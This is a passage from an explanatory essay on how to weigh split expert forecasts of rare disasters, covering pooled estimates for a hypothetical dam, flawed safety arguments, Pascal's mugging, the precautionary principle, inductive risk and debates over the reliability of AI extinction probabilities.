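These tests are of little help with the dam, because the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.2% from one of 5.1%. If the dam holds, the two forecasts score within 0.003 of each other, yet the difference between them decides whether the town should spend $1 million. The tests also use questions on which forecasters mostly disagree by ordinary amounts, so they don't show how to treat a panel whose camps are 500-fold apart. For a decision about a rare disaster, the linear pool seems the better starting point, because the expected loss depends on the probability itself and not on its order of magnitude. But the town should use it only if the minority might have the better model, and the lottery example shows that this is sometimes plainly false.

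A pooled figure also hides the value of finding out which camp is right. Suppose that drilling into the concrete would settle the question for certain, and that the town gives the ten a 10% chance of being right. Nine times in ten, the drilling would support the majority, and the town would leave the reservoir full at an expected loss of $0.1 million. One time in ten, it would support the minority, and the town would pay $1 million to empty the reservoir. The expected cost is $0.19 million, compared with $1 million for emptying the reservoir straight away, so the drilling is worth up to about $0.8 million. If all 100 engineers had said 5.1%, the drilling would have no such disagreement to settle.

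If each camp expects the same risk every winter, one quiet winter cuts the ten engineers' credibility roughly in half and lowers the pooled estimate for the next winter to 2.7%. After three quiet winters the estimate is 0.8%, low enough to keep the reservoir full. Under this method, a warning about a repeated danger therefore loses force fairly quickly, unlike a warning about a single event in the distant future. This holds only if the warners gave a high enough probability for quiet periods to count against them.

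### When a tiny estimate is too good to be true

Ninety engineers who say 0.1% deserve as much scrutiny as ten who say 50%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a very small probability is only as good as the reasoning behind it. An expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe has really calculated the chance that it will happen if the calculation is sound. To get the chance that it will happen, one has to add the cases in which the calculation is wrong:

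P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at only one in a thousand. The reader thinks disaster is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total chance of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

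One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals which estimated that, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

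An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at between 20 and 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out lithium-7's contribution. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

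The paper's main test case is physicists' own safety reports. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, an analysis considered whether it could make a dangerous form of matter that would convert the whole planet. It put the chance below two in a billion for each year of running. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The analysis did contain a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies, but observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out and repaired the argument only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in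 a trillion a year.

Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, which some critics feared could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety case was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and nobody had an argument for a figure that low. Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a leading safety analysis, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). On Ord and colleagues' reasoning, an outsider can learn almost nothing from such a number except that the physicists see no way for the disaster to happen, because the chance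 that their analysis contains an error is far larger.

The trouble with this reasoning is that the chance of disaster given a flaw is usually a guess. In the one-in-a-billion example, lowering that guess from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the total two in a billion, and the alarming result disappears. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to use, but they do not think the problem is hopeless. A second, independent argument leaves less room for error, and Mangano's analysis had three. Black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and natural ones would already have revealed the danger. If both arguments failed, the continued existence of old, dense stars would still rule out any black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly.

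The correction matters most for estimates close to 0% or 100%. A one-in-a-million chance of error makes no practical difference to an estimate of 10%. Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of doom from AI is as sensitive to the correction as an estimate of 0.01%. If his argument has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and doom is 10% likely if it is wrong, the figure falls to about 91%.

Applied to the dam, the formula gives the same result as the linear pool. Let A be the ninety engineers' argument, give it a 10% chance of being wrong, and use the ten engineers' 50% as the risk if it is. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.1%. Averaging therefore means assuming that the chance that the majority is wrong and the minority is right equals the minority's share of the panel. A town can reject that assumption and use its own figure, but with these stakes it should still empty the reservoir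 unless it thinks the chance that the ten are right is below about 1.8%.

### One alarmist among a thousand

Multiplying probabilities by harms seems to let a single crank direct the world's budget by predicting a bad enough disaster. If 999 of 1,000 experts rule a catastrophe out and one is certain of it, the average of their estimates (the linear pool) is 0.1%. If the catastrophe is a $100 million flood, the expected loss is $100,000, and a $1 million precaution isn't worth buying. But if the lone expert says that everyone will die, the expected loss is 0.1% of eight billion people, or eight million deaths, and almost any precaution looks worth buying.

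*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this worry into a dialogue. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that he will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger suggests valuing the money in the wallet at one happy day, and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal, who is committed to maximising expected value, hands over the wallet.

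Philosophers call the conclusion fanaticism. It holds that any sure thing, however good, is worse than a tiny chance of something sufficiently better, no matter how tiny the chance. Applied to disasters, it implies that a tiny chance of a sufficiently great harm justifies any finite sacrifice. Most people think this absurd, but *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that rejecting it has absurd consequences as well. It seems reasonable to give up the certain rescue of one person for a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion. It seems equally reasonable to accept another tiny drop in probability to save vastly more people, and so on. After enough of these trades, each of which seems to be an improvement, there is almost no chance of saving anybody.

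*Tiny probabilities of great value* tells a story in which the same steps lead to ruin. The devil offers a dying person ten more happy years instead of one, with a 99.9% chance of success and immediate death otherwise. He then keeps offering to multiply the years by ten for another 0.1% of risk. After 50,000 trades, the chance of surviving is below one in 10²¹. To avoid this, the person must refuse some trade that looks just as good as the one before it.

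Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes let their choices depend on remote events that they cannot affect, such as those in ancient Egypt, and has since defended that argument against critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. But *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows that several of the appealing principles behind such arguments contradict each other when the number of possible outcomes is infinite. Every known decision rule has some strange results, so strange results do not by themselves discredit expected loss.

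The lone alarmist is an easier problem than the mugger, because an outsider need not weight every expert equally. The 0.1% came from assuming that a person who disagrees with 999 colleagues is as likely to be right as any of them, which few people would assume. Certainty about something that has never happened is also a reason to trust the speaker less. If the town thinks the alarmist has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the eight million expected deaths become 8,000. The weights can also reflect past accuracy. A determined mugger could respond by threatening a bigger disaster, so weights solve the problem in principle only if credibility falls at least as fast as the claims grow. Bostrom's Pascal starts out reasoning this way, giving the mugger a one-in-a-thousand chance of repaying 100 livres and a much lower chance of repaying 20,000.

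Certainty distorts the geometric mean of odds more. A probability of 100% means infinite odds, so one certain expert among 1,000 raises the pooled estimate to 100%, unless another expert says 0%, which makes the result undefined. Dietrich and List avoid this by allowing only probabilities above zero and below one. If one expert says 99.9999% and the other 999 say 0.1%, the pooled estimate stays close to 0.1%.

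### Ignoring very small chances

Some philosophers would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, by Bradley Monton, defends this on the grounds that people live only once. Expected values describe what happens on average over many repetitions, and someone who keeps taking long shots will probably end up poor, or dead, before one succeeds. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that the evidence is often too coarse to distinguish one chance in a billion from one in a trillion, so rounding both to zero may lose no real information.

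A cut-off has drawbacks, though. Suppose the town council ignores any risk below one in 10,000. A 0.1% chance of a burst over a winter of 100 nights is about one in 100,000 each night, so a council that considered each night separately would ignore a total risk ten times its cut-off. The same problem arises when many towns decide separately. If 10,000 towns each ignore a one-in-20,000 risk of flooding, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will flood. Wilkinson doubts that people can be trusted to choose a sensible cut-off, since they already ignore risks that are far from tiny. In the studies he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

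Wilkinson replies to Monton that many people making many decisions shape the world, so long shots can succeed for the group even if they fail for nearly every individual. That works for charities and perhaps for dams. It is weaker for human extinction, because a species cannot average its losses over repeated tries. Monton's argument can even favour caution there, since the unrepeatable gamble is the one that might kill everybody.

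Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a theory must either be reckless and stake everything on tiny chances, be timid and refuse vast improvements to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The problem arises for harms as well as benefits, and in more realistic cases than Bostrom's, which involves magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint, and the argument rests on plausible facts about humanity's long future and a realistic, though extremely small, chance that an everyday action will change it.

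Some tiny chances of catastrophe cancel out. Critics told Ord and colleagues that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. The researchers replied that, because there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. The same reasoning is useful for judging a lone alarmist who cannot say how the disaster would come about. If someone can describe a specific mechanism and say which precaution would stop it, the chances no longer cancel out, even if the mechanism is improbable.

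### A tenth of a field

Unlike the mugger, the ten engineers do not rely on astronomical stakes, since the town should act even if the loss would be only 100 times the cost of acting. To bring the linear pool below 1%, the town would have to give each of them less than about a sixth of the weight it gives a colleague, although they passed the same exams and inspected the same dam. There may be good reasons to do that, but their being outnumbered is a weak one, because the average already accounts for how many engineers are on each side.

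If the ten all took their 50% from the same lecture, the town should count them as one estimate, which lowers the linear pool to 0.65%, below the threshold. Likewise, if the ninety all relied on one computer model while the ten worked separately, counting the model once gives a pooled estimate of about 45%. An outsider deciding whether to act would learn more by asking how many independent investigations support each camp than by counting its members more exactly.

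*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the corresponding argument about AI, using the *Challenger* space shuttle as its model. It argues that the larger the possible harm, the lower the bar a warning must clear to deserve attention. To the objection that this is Pascal's mugging, it answers that the probabilities of disaster that people in the field claim are "very far from tiny". That is true of Hubinger's 10%, which defeats the charge of fanaticism but does not show that 10% is a good estimate. On that point, the paper replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers routinely have to work with rough, disputed judgements because doing nothing is also a choice.

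## Taking precautions on a credible warning

Averaging experts' forecasts works only if the experts give probabilities. The IPCC gave no probability for a two-metre rise in sea level, and a coastal planner who waits for one may run out of time to build a sea wall. Many governments and environmental lawyers hold that a serious and plausible warning can justify protection before anybody agrees how likely the harm is. This idea, which takes several forms, is called the precautionary principle.

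### A weak rule and a strong one

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under it, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not put off cost-effective protection of the environment merely because the science is not yet certain. A town council that accepted this weak version could not refuse to empty a reservoir merely because the engineers had not proved that the dam would burst, but it could still refuse because emptying the reservoir cost too much.

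In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. The text appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), published by SEHN, the environmental health network that convened the meeting. When an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", it calls for precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Under this version, the harm need not be serious or irreversible, the measures need not be cost-effective, and the dam's owner has to show that the dam is safe. The participants included people from Greenpeace and a steelworkers' union but nobody from a manufacturer.

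The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) took a position between the two. It held that a lack of proof of cause and effect should not justify inaction, but it did not make it a general rule that producers must prove their products safe. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives already carry that burden in Europe, because they need approval before they can sell their products.

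Critics of the precautionary principle say that its weak version is trivial and its strong version irrational, which Steel calls the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The charge of triviality seems overstated. The weak version rejects the demand for certainty before acting, which would be trivial only if nobody made that demand, and the tobacco companies' campaign of doubt relied on people who did.

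### The least bad worst case

Maximin is a more exact rule for deciding without probabilities. It means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a $100 million flood if the town leaves its reservoir full, and a $1 million loss if it empties it. Under maximin, the town should empty the reservoir, and nobody has to estimate the chance of a burst. But the rule would also require emptying it at a cost of $99 million, even if every engineer put the chance of a burst at one in a billion, so it is absurd as a general rule.

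The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) therefore restricts it to cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. The people deciding either lack probabilities or have good reason to doubt the ones they have, they care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and they face outcomes they cannot accept. In later work he added that the threat must be realistic.

Gardiner thinks that climate change meets the conditions. Some of its possible outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probabilities of abrupt changes. Even opponents of emissions cuts accepted an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world output. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that a permanent 2% loss would delay a doubling of American income per head from 2060 to 2062. Warnings about AI fit the conditions less neatly, because people who expect new medicines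 from AI would care about what they might lose in a pause.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy to teach us anything. When they hold, maximin agrees with rules that contradict it elsewhere. One such rule is minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible regret, meaning how far a choice falls short of what would have been best in hindsight. If emptying the reservoir costs $1 million, the largest possible regret is $1 million from emptying it and $99 million from leaving it full, so both rules favour emptying. If emptying costs $60 million, maximin still favours it, because a $60 million loss is smaller than a $100 million one. But the largest possible regret is now $60 million from emptying and $40 million from leaving the reservoir full, so minimax regret favours leaving it full. People argue about costly precautions like this one, which Gardiner's conditions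 do not cover.

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, proposes using the principle more widely. He argues that experts can nearly always attach some probability to a danger, but the figure may be too vague to multiply by a loss. If they can say only that the chance of a burst lies between 0.001% and 10%, the expected loss is anywhere from $1,000 to $10 million, and the action threshold of 1% falls inside the range. Hopster would have the town plan for 10%, as long as the evidence makes the whole range realistic. The philosopher John Broome would have it make its best single estimate and weigh costs and benefits as usual. Hopster thinks such an estimate gives false precision. But his own method also selects a number, and the town should at least know that it is choosing the most pessimistic one.

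*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two reasons why a town might do that. One is ambiguity aversion, or acting as if the odds were unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely. The other is risk avoidance, or giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. Ambiguity aversion is relevant when a panel is split, because an outsider cannot tell which camp's odds to believe. Risk avoidance applies equally whether or not the panel agrees.

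### When the precaution is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection to the strong version. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he argues that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because precautions carry risks of their own. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Slow, careful testing protects patients from bad drugs but also delays their access to good ones.

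Sunstein gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. Lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost over $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ran from six a year to more than 100. But regulation can also cause deaths, because the expense makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million that regulation costs. At those rates the new limit would have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year, possibly more than it prevented. He grants that researchers dispute the link, but a principle that requires action on disputed risks must apply to this one too. The philosopher Neil Manson went further, arguing that any precaution might, for all anyone knows, lead to a catastrophe.

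Manson's version is easier to answer. Nearly all defenders of the principle require a threat to be realistic before it counts, and if a bare possibility of harm is not enough to justify a precaution, it is not enough to forbid one either. Steel points out that this does not answer Sunstein, because the precaution's own harms may also be realistic. Steel also rejects a defence by the philosopher Per Sandin, who holds that an action is precautionary only with respect to the danger at hand. Giving antibiotics before surgery, for example, is a precaution against infection, whatever its effect on resistant bacteria. Steel sees no reason why doctors setting a general practice should ignore resistance.

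His own answer is that precautions should be proportionate, which Hopster summarizes as two requirements. Consistency means that a precaution must not be worse than the danger it addresses, and efficiency means keeping its side effects as small as possible. Suppose that five doctors warn the council that a winter without the reservoir could leave the hospital short of water. If the council acted on the ten engineers' warning, it must judge the doctors' warning by the same standard. It may then reject emptying the reservoir but accept lowering the water halfway or installing sirens. The European Commission also counts funding research and informing the public as precautions, and these seldom carry risks serious enough to trigger the principle again.

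This reply works, but it brings the strong version closer to ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Sunstein himself would accept a principle that gave unlikely catastrophes careful attention and balanced all the risks. The remaining dispute is over who has to produce the evidence and what to do until there is enough.

### How much evidence is enough

Nobody can prove a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier choices in research, such as how to classify a borderline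 tissue sample in a study of whether dioxin causes cancer.

The same reasoning bears on when an expert should speak up. Let p be the chance that a danger is real, C the harm done by a false alarm and L the harm done by a missed warning. Silence has an expected cost of p × L, and speaking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Speaking is therefore better whenever

p > C / (C + L)

If a missed warning would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an expert should give the warning whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. An expert who waits to be 95% sure is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a missed warning. That standard may suit a physicist announcing a new particle, but it is hard to defend for an engineer who suspects that a dam is unsafe.

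According to Steel, the most common objection is that Rudner confused accepting a hypothesis with acting as if it were true. An engineer can doubt that the dam will burst, putting the chance at 5%, and still advise emptying the reservoir. On this view, scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that "the chance is 5%" is itself a claim that somebody must accept on limited evidence. Whichever side is right, an engineer who says nothing until the case is proved is making a decision that belongs to the town.

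Scientists who adjust their estimates because of the harm an error could do should say so. The European Commission distinguishes the margins that scientists build into their estimates, such as safety factors for chemicals in food, from the caution that officials add when they decide what to do. If an engineer privately doubles an estimate to be safe and the council then doubles its precautions, the town unknowingly pays for both margins.

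Readers often learn only that a danger is "not established". This can mean that nobody has looked, that the studies were too small to detect the harm, or that good, thorough studies found little. Only the last is reassuring. The World Health Organization's review of prescription drugs in drinking water was reassuring in this way, because the doses were typically less than a thousandth of the smallest dose that has any medical effect.

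### What people would pay to be safe

Americans were nonetheless willing to pay a good deal to remove those traces from their water. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) reported surveys on three hazards: drug traces, the chemical BPA in plastic bottles, and the weedkiller atrazine in tap water. Each respondent read a short description of a hazard and said whether they would pay a stated yearly sum to eliminate it.

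| Hazard | Respondents | Average payment a year | Believed they were at risk | Not sure | Believed they were not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug traces | 4,462 | $157 | – | – | – |
| BPA | 2,797 | $159 | $205 | $174 | $60 |
| Atrazine | 812 | $147 | $229 | $168 | $83 |

People who were unsure whether a hazard affected them would pay much closer to what worried people would pay for protection than to what unworried people would. For atrazine, 48% of the sample were unsure and only 15% thought they were at risk, so most of the demand for protection came from the unsure group.

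Viscusi and colleagues consider the sums far too high. Americans usually value small cuts in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, paying $157 a year would make sense only if drug traces killed about 5,100 Americans annually, roughly as many as die from injuries at work. The comparison is a little unfair, because the survey described the other two hazards in terms of hormones, urinary trouble and birth defects in animals, and people may pay to avoid those as well as death. People who thought atrazine posed no risk to them would still pay $83, so they were probably paying partly to protect others or to please the interviewer.

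In the drug survey, the share of people willing to pay $200 fell by six percentage points between the first two rounds in 2008 and the later ones, as news coverage grew. Viscusi and colleagues think that more coverage without identified victims made the hazard look minor. The financial crash of autumn 2008, which came before the later rounds, may also have contributed to the drop.

They draw a general lesson against "better safe than sorry", because regulators who plan for the upper end of every range can spend enormous sums on small dangers. At 99 American toxic waste sites, the median cost of preventing one case of cancer was $10.9 billion, even on cautious assumptions about the risk. They add that when a gamble repeats, an uncertain risk can be better than a known one with the same average. If ten engineers give a dam a 50% chance of failing next winter and ninety give it 0.1%, it is as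 dangerous that winter as a dam to which all 100 give 5.1%. But if each dam's true risk stays the same every year, the first has an 89% chance of lasting ten winters and the second 59%, because the first is probably sound.

This is a good reason to prefer the first dam to the second, but it is not a good reason to sleep below either one while the reservoir can be emptied cheaply. Viscusi and colleagues accept leaning towards caution in one case, when one choice can be undone and the other cannot. A government that leaves a valley undeveloped can build there later, and the town can likewise refill its reservoir in spring.

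### Which warnings count

Someone has to decide which warnings are credible enough to justify precautions. Hopster gives the example of people who fear that 5G phone networks will damage their health. Defenders of precaution commonly hold that the greater the feared harm, the less evidence they need before acting. Hopster applies this only after a threat has passed a minimum test of plausibility, so a frightening claim without evidence does not justify precautions just because it is frightening. To judge plausibility, he looks for a well-understood mechanism, independent lines of evidence, historical precedents, and the level and quality of agreement among experts.

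A study might put the chance of an ice sheet's collapse at 18% but have only an even chance of being sound. Hopster multiplies the two figures, which gives 9%. That leaves out the possibility that the study is wrong and the ice collapses anyway, which Ord and colleagues include in their formula for flawed arguments. If the chance of collapse is 10% when the study is wrong, the total is 14%. Doubts about a study usually make its warning less alarming, but not by as much as multiplying the two figures would suggest.

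In 1998, appeal judges at the WTO, which settles trade disputes between governments, ruled on Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. One expert had put the risk at between zero and one in a million. The judges said that a government cannot justify a ban by the doubt that always remains in science, but that it need not show a risk of any minimum size. They also accepted that a responsible government may act on a dissenting view from qualified and respected scientists. Europe still lost because its studies did not deal specifically with hormone residues in meat from treated cattle.

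Two years later the European Commission addressed scientific minorities in its guidelines. Evans (2000) reported for Reuters that a draft allowed a minority's views to justify action. The final text asks officials only to take "due account" of those views, "provided the credibility and reputation of this fraction are recognised". It does not specify whose recognition counts. If the minority's own colleagues decide, the majority can dismiss a warning because it thinks poorly of the people who give it, which is roughly what Hansen remembered happening to Mercer over the Antarctic ice.

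On the precautionary view, a minority does not need to reach a certain size for its warning to justify precautions. Its size is one sign of how plausible the warning is, but the majority's reasons for disagreeing matter more. If the ninety engineers have never drilled into the dam and simply see no cause for alarm, they have not answered the ten who describe a crack and explain how it could spread. But the warning loses most of its force if three of the ninety have drilled where the ten said the crack would be and found sound concrete. For this reason, the Commission's guidelines treat precautions as provisional. Officials should keep them while the evidence is incomplete and the risk looks too high, fund the research that would settle the matter, and change them when the results arrive.

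## Discounting the alarm

The engineers who describe a crack give the town a specific danger to prepare for, but people who warn of an unprecedented catastrophe often give only a probability. Sceptics think the public should heavily discount such warnings or ignore them. They argue that the probabilities have no basis, that people who fear a danger are likelier to become experts on it and may profit from warning about it, that fear spreads faster than evidence, and that every past prediction of the end has failed. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

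### Numbers without a method

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. One is to count similar past cases, known as a reference class, as an insurer does when pricing a driver's policy. Extinction by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has such a theory of how technology and governments will develop.

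That leaves the forecaster's record, which may not carry over from one subject to another. Having called many elections correctly, for example, doesn't make someone credible when they predict that aliens will land within a year. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists and proven forecasters debate extinction for months. The specialists' median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, the forecasters' was 0.38%, and few people changed their minds. Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks that averaging many of them, as the linear pool does, only produces another baseless number.

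Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring forecasts cannot identify people who exaggerate rare risks. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and by very little, while luck changes both scores a good deal. If they forecast different sets of events, it would take about a trillion events for the Brier score to show with 95% confidence that the first is better.

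The figure of a trillion assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores alike, and roughly a thousand questions with true probabilities below 1% would be enough. Gross exaggeration would take fewer questions to detect. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, the forecasts would look doubtful, because there would be only about a 5% chance of that result if they were right. So scoring can test people's judgement of ordinary small risks, but it doesn't solve the problem about the aliens.

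Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unprecedented events can still help policymakers, and that stating them lets others see who predicts AI's progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's progress and its economic effects but object to using forecasts of extinction to make policy.

But a government still has to choose what to do in the meantime, even if it refuses to name a probability. A council that leaves the reservoir full, when emptying it would cost 1% of the damage from a flood, is acting as if the chance of a burst were below 1%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence on AI catastrophe. He adds that experts' subjective judgement may still be the best evidence available, and that officials can handle uncertainty in ways other than asking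 for a probability.

The missing data also undermine reassuring numbers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that an estimate based on the deaths AI has caused so far would probably put the chance of extinction very low, but it would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and a reader commenting on their essay similarly asked how anyone could know that if forecasts of extinction are so unreliable.

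Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who urge governments to restrict people's freedom, because a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious argument about who has to justify their position, but it is no reason to think the danger is small.

### Who becomes an expert on a danger

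Selection effects can make an average of honest estimates too high, because the people giving them are not typical. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that many researchers go into AI because they believe it can change the world, and that people who believe this will readily believe it can also end the world. They say a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. The forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about human extinction.

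Suppose the profession has 1,000 engineers, and 20 of them had a bad feeling about the dam before anyone inspected it. Ten of the 20 volunteered for the panel, as did 90 of the other 980. The worried engineers are then 10% of the panel but only 2% of the profession. If the town gives them 2% of the weight, the linear pool falls from 5.1% to 1.1%, barely above the action threshold.

This correction is right only if the worry came before the inspection. If the ten volunteers were as calm as everyone else until they saw the concrete, the town should not discount their warning, because the rest of the profession has never inspected the dam. Real cases are probably a mixture. A researcher may enter a field half-worried and grow more worried because of what the work shows, and an outsider can seldom tell how much of the final estimate came from the earlier worry and how much from the evidence.

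Selection can also lower the count of worried experts. People who think a technology is too dangerous may refuse to build it, or may leave, as Hinton did when he quit Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. A poll of a company's remaining staff would miss them.

Financial interests can also motivate both alarm and reassurance. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who described some of those who warn about AI as "self-interested opportunists", meaning executives who would gain from rules that shut out new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI himself, so he stands to gain if the public is not alarmed. Companies that sell a product usually have more to gain from reassurance than from fear, as the tobacco industry did. Even Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, an essay mostly about the public's excessive fears, grants that experts have their own biases and cites accounts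 of links between corporate funding and research findings.

If someone profits from alarm, that is a reason to give their warning less weight, but it is not evidence of safety. If a contractor who sells dam repairs calls every dam unsafe, his report should leave the town's estimate of the danger unchanged. Shendruk makes a related complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as fraud with faked videos. This complaint is about priorities, and it could be correct whether the chance of extinction was high or low.

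### Fear that outruns the evidence

Sunstein uses the term probability neglect for people's habit of reacting to how bad an outcome would be while paying little attention to how likely it is. His clearest evidence is a study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid an experiment that carried some chance of a $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. Other participants, who faced a short, painful but harmless electric shock, would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of it and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

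Sunstein then ran his own experiment, asking 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one of two levels of risk, described either plainly or with gruesome detail about the cancer.

| Risk removed | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

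A tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% after the plain description and by 81% after the gruesome one. Sunstein predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Over both descriptions, people paid only about twice as much to remove ten times the risk, and this result was significant. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports stronger results. The payment people would accept to face a painful shock was the same whether the chance of the shock was 1% or 100%.

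Neglecting probability can also make people complacent. When researchers told participants that the chance of dying on any one car trip was one in four million, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Across 50,000 trips, that risk adds up to more than a 1% chance of being killed.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue in *Fear of Democracy* that disputes over risk are partly disputes over cultural values, and that Sunstein's preference for expert cost-benefit analysis obscures this. Sunstein accepts that people reasonably care whether a risk is voluntary or falls mainly on the poor, but he doubts that these concerns explain most of their disagreement with experts.

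He makes a larger concession in passing when he says that focusing on the worst case, as the maximin rule recommends, may be sensible if nobody can assign a probability. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of extinction by AI. Sceptics who agree with them cannot easily blame the public for neglecting that probability.

Individual reactions like these can spread through a society. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. Someone with little information hears others express a fear and adopts it, which makes the fear more familiar to the next person. Others hide their doubts or pretend to agree because they want approval. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and they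 call the campaigners, companies and officials who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

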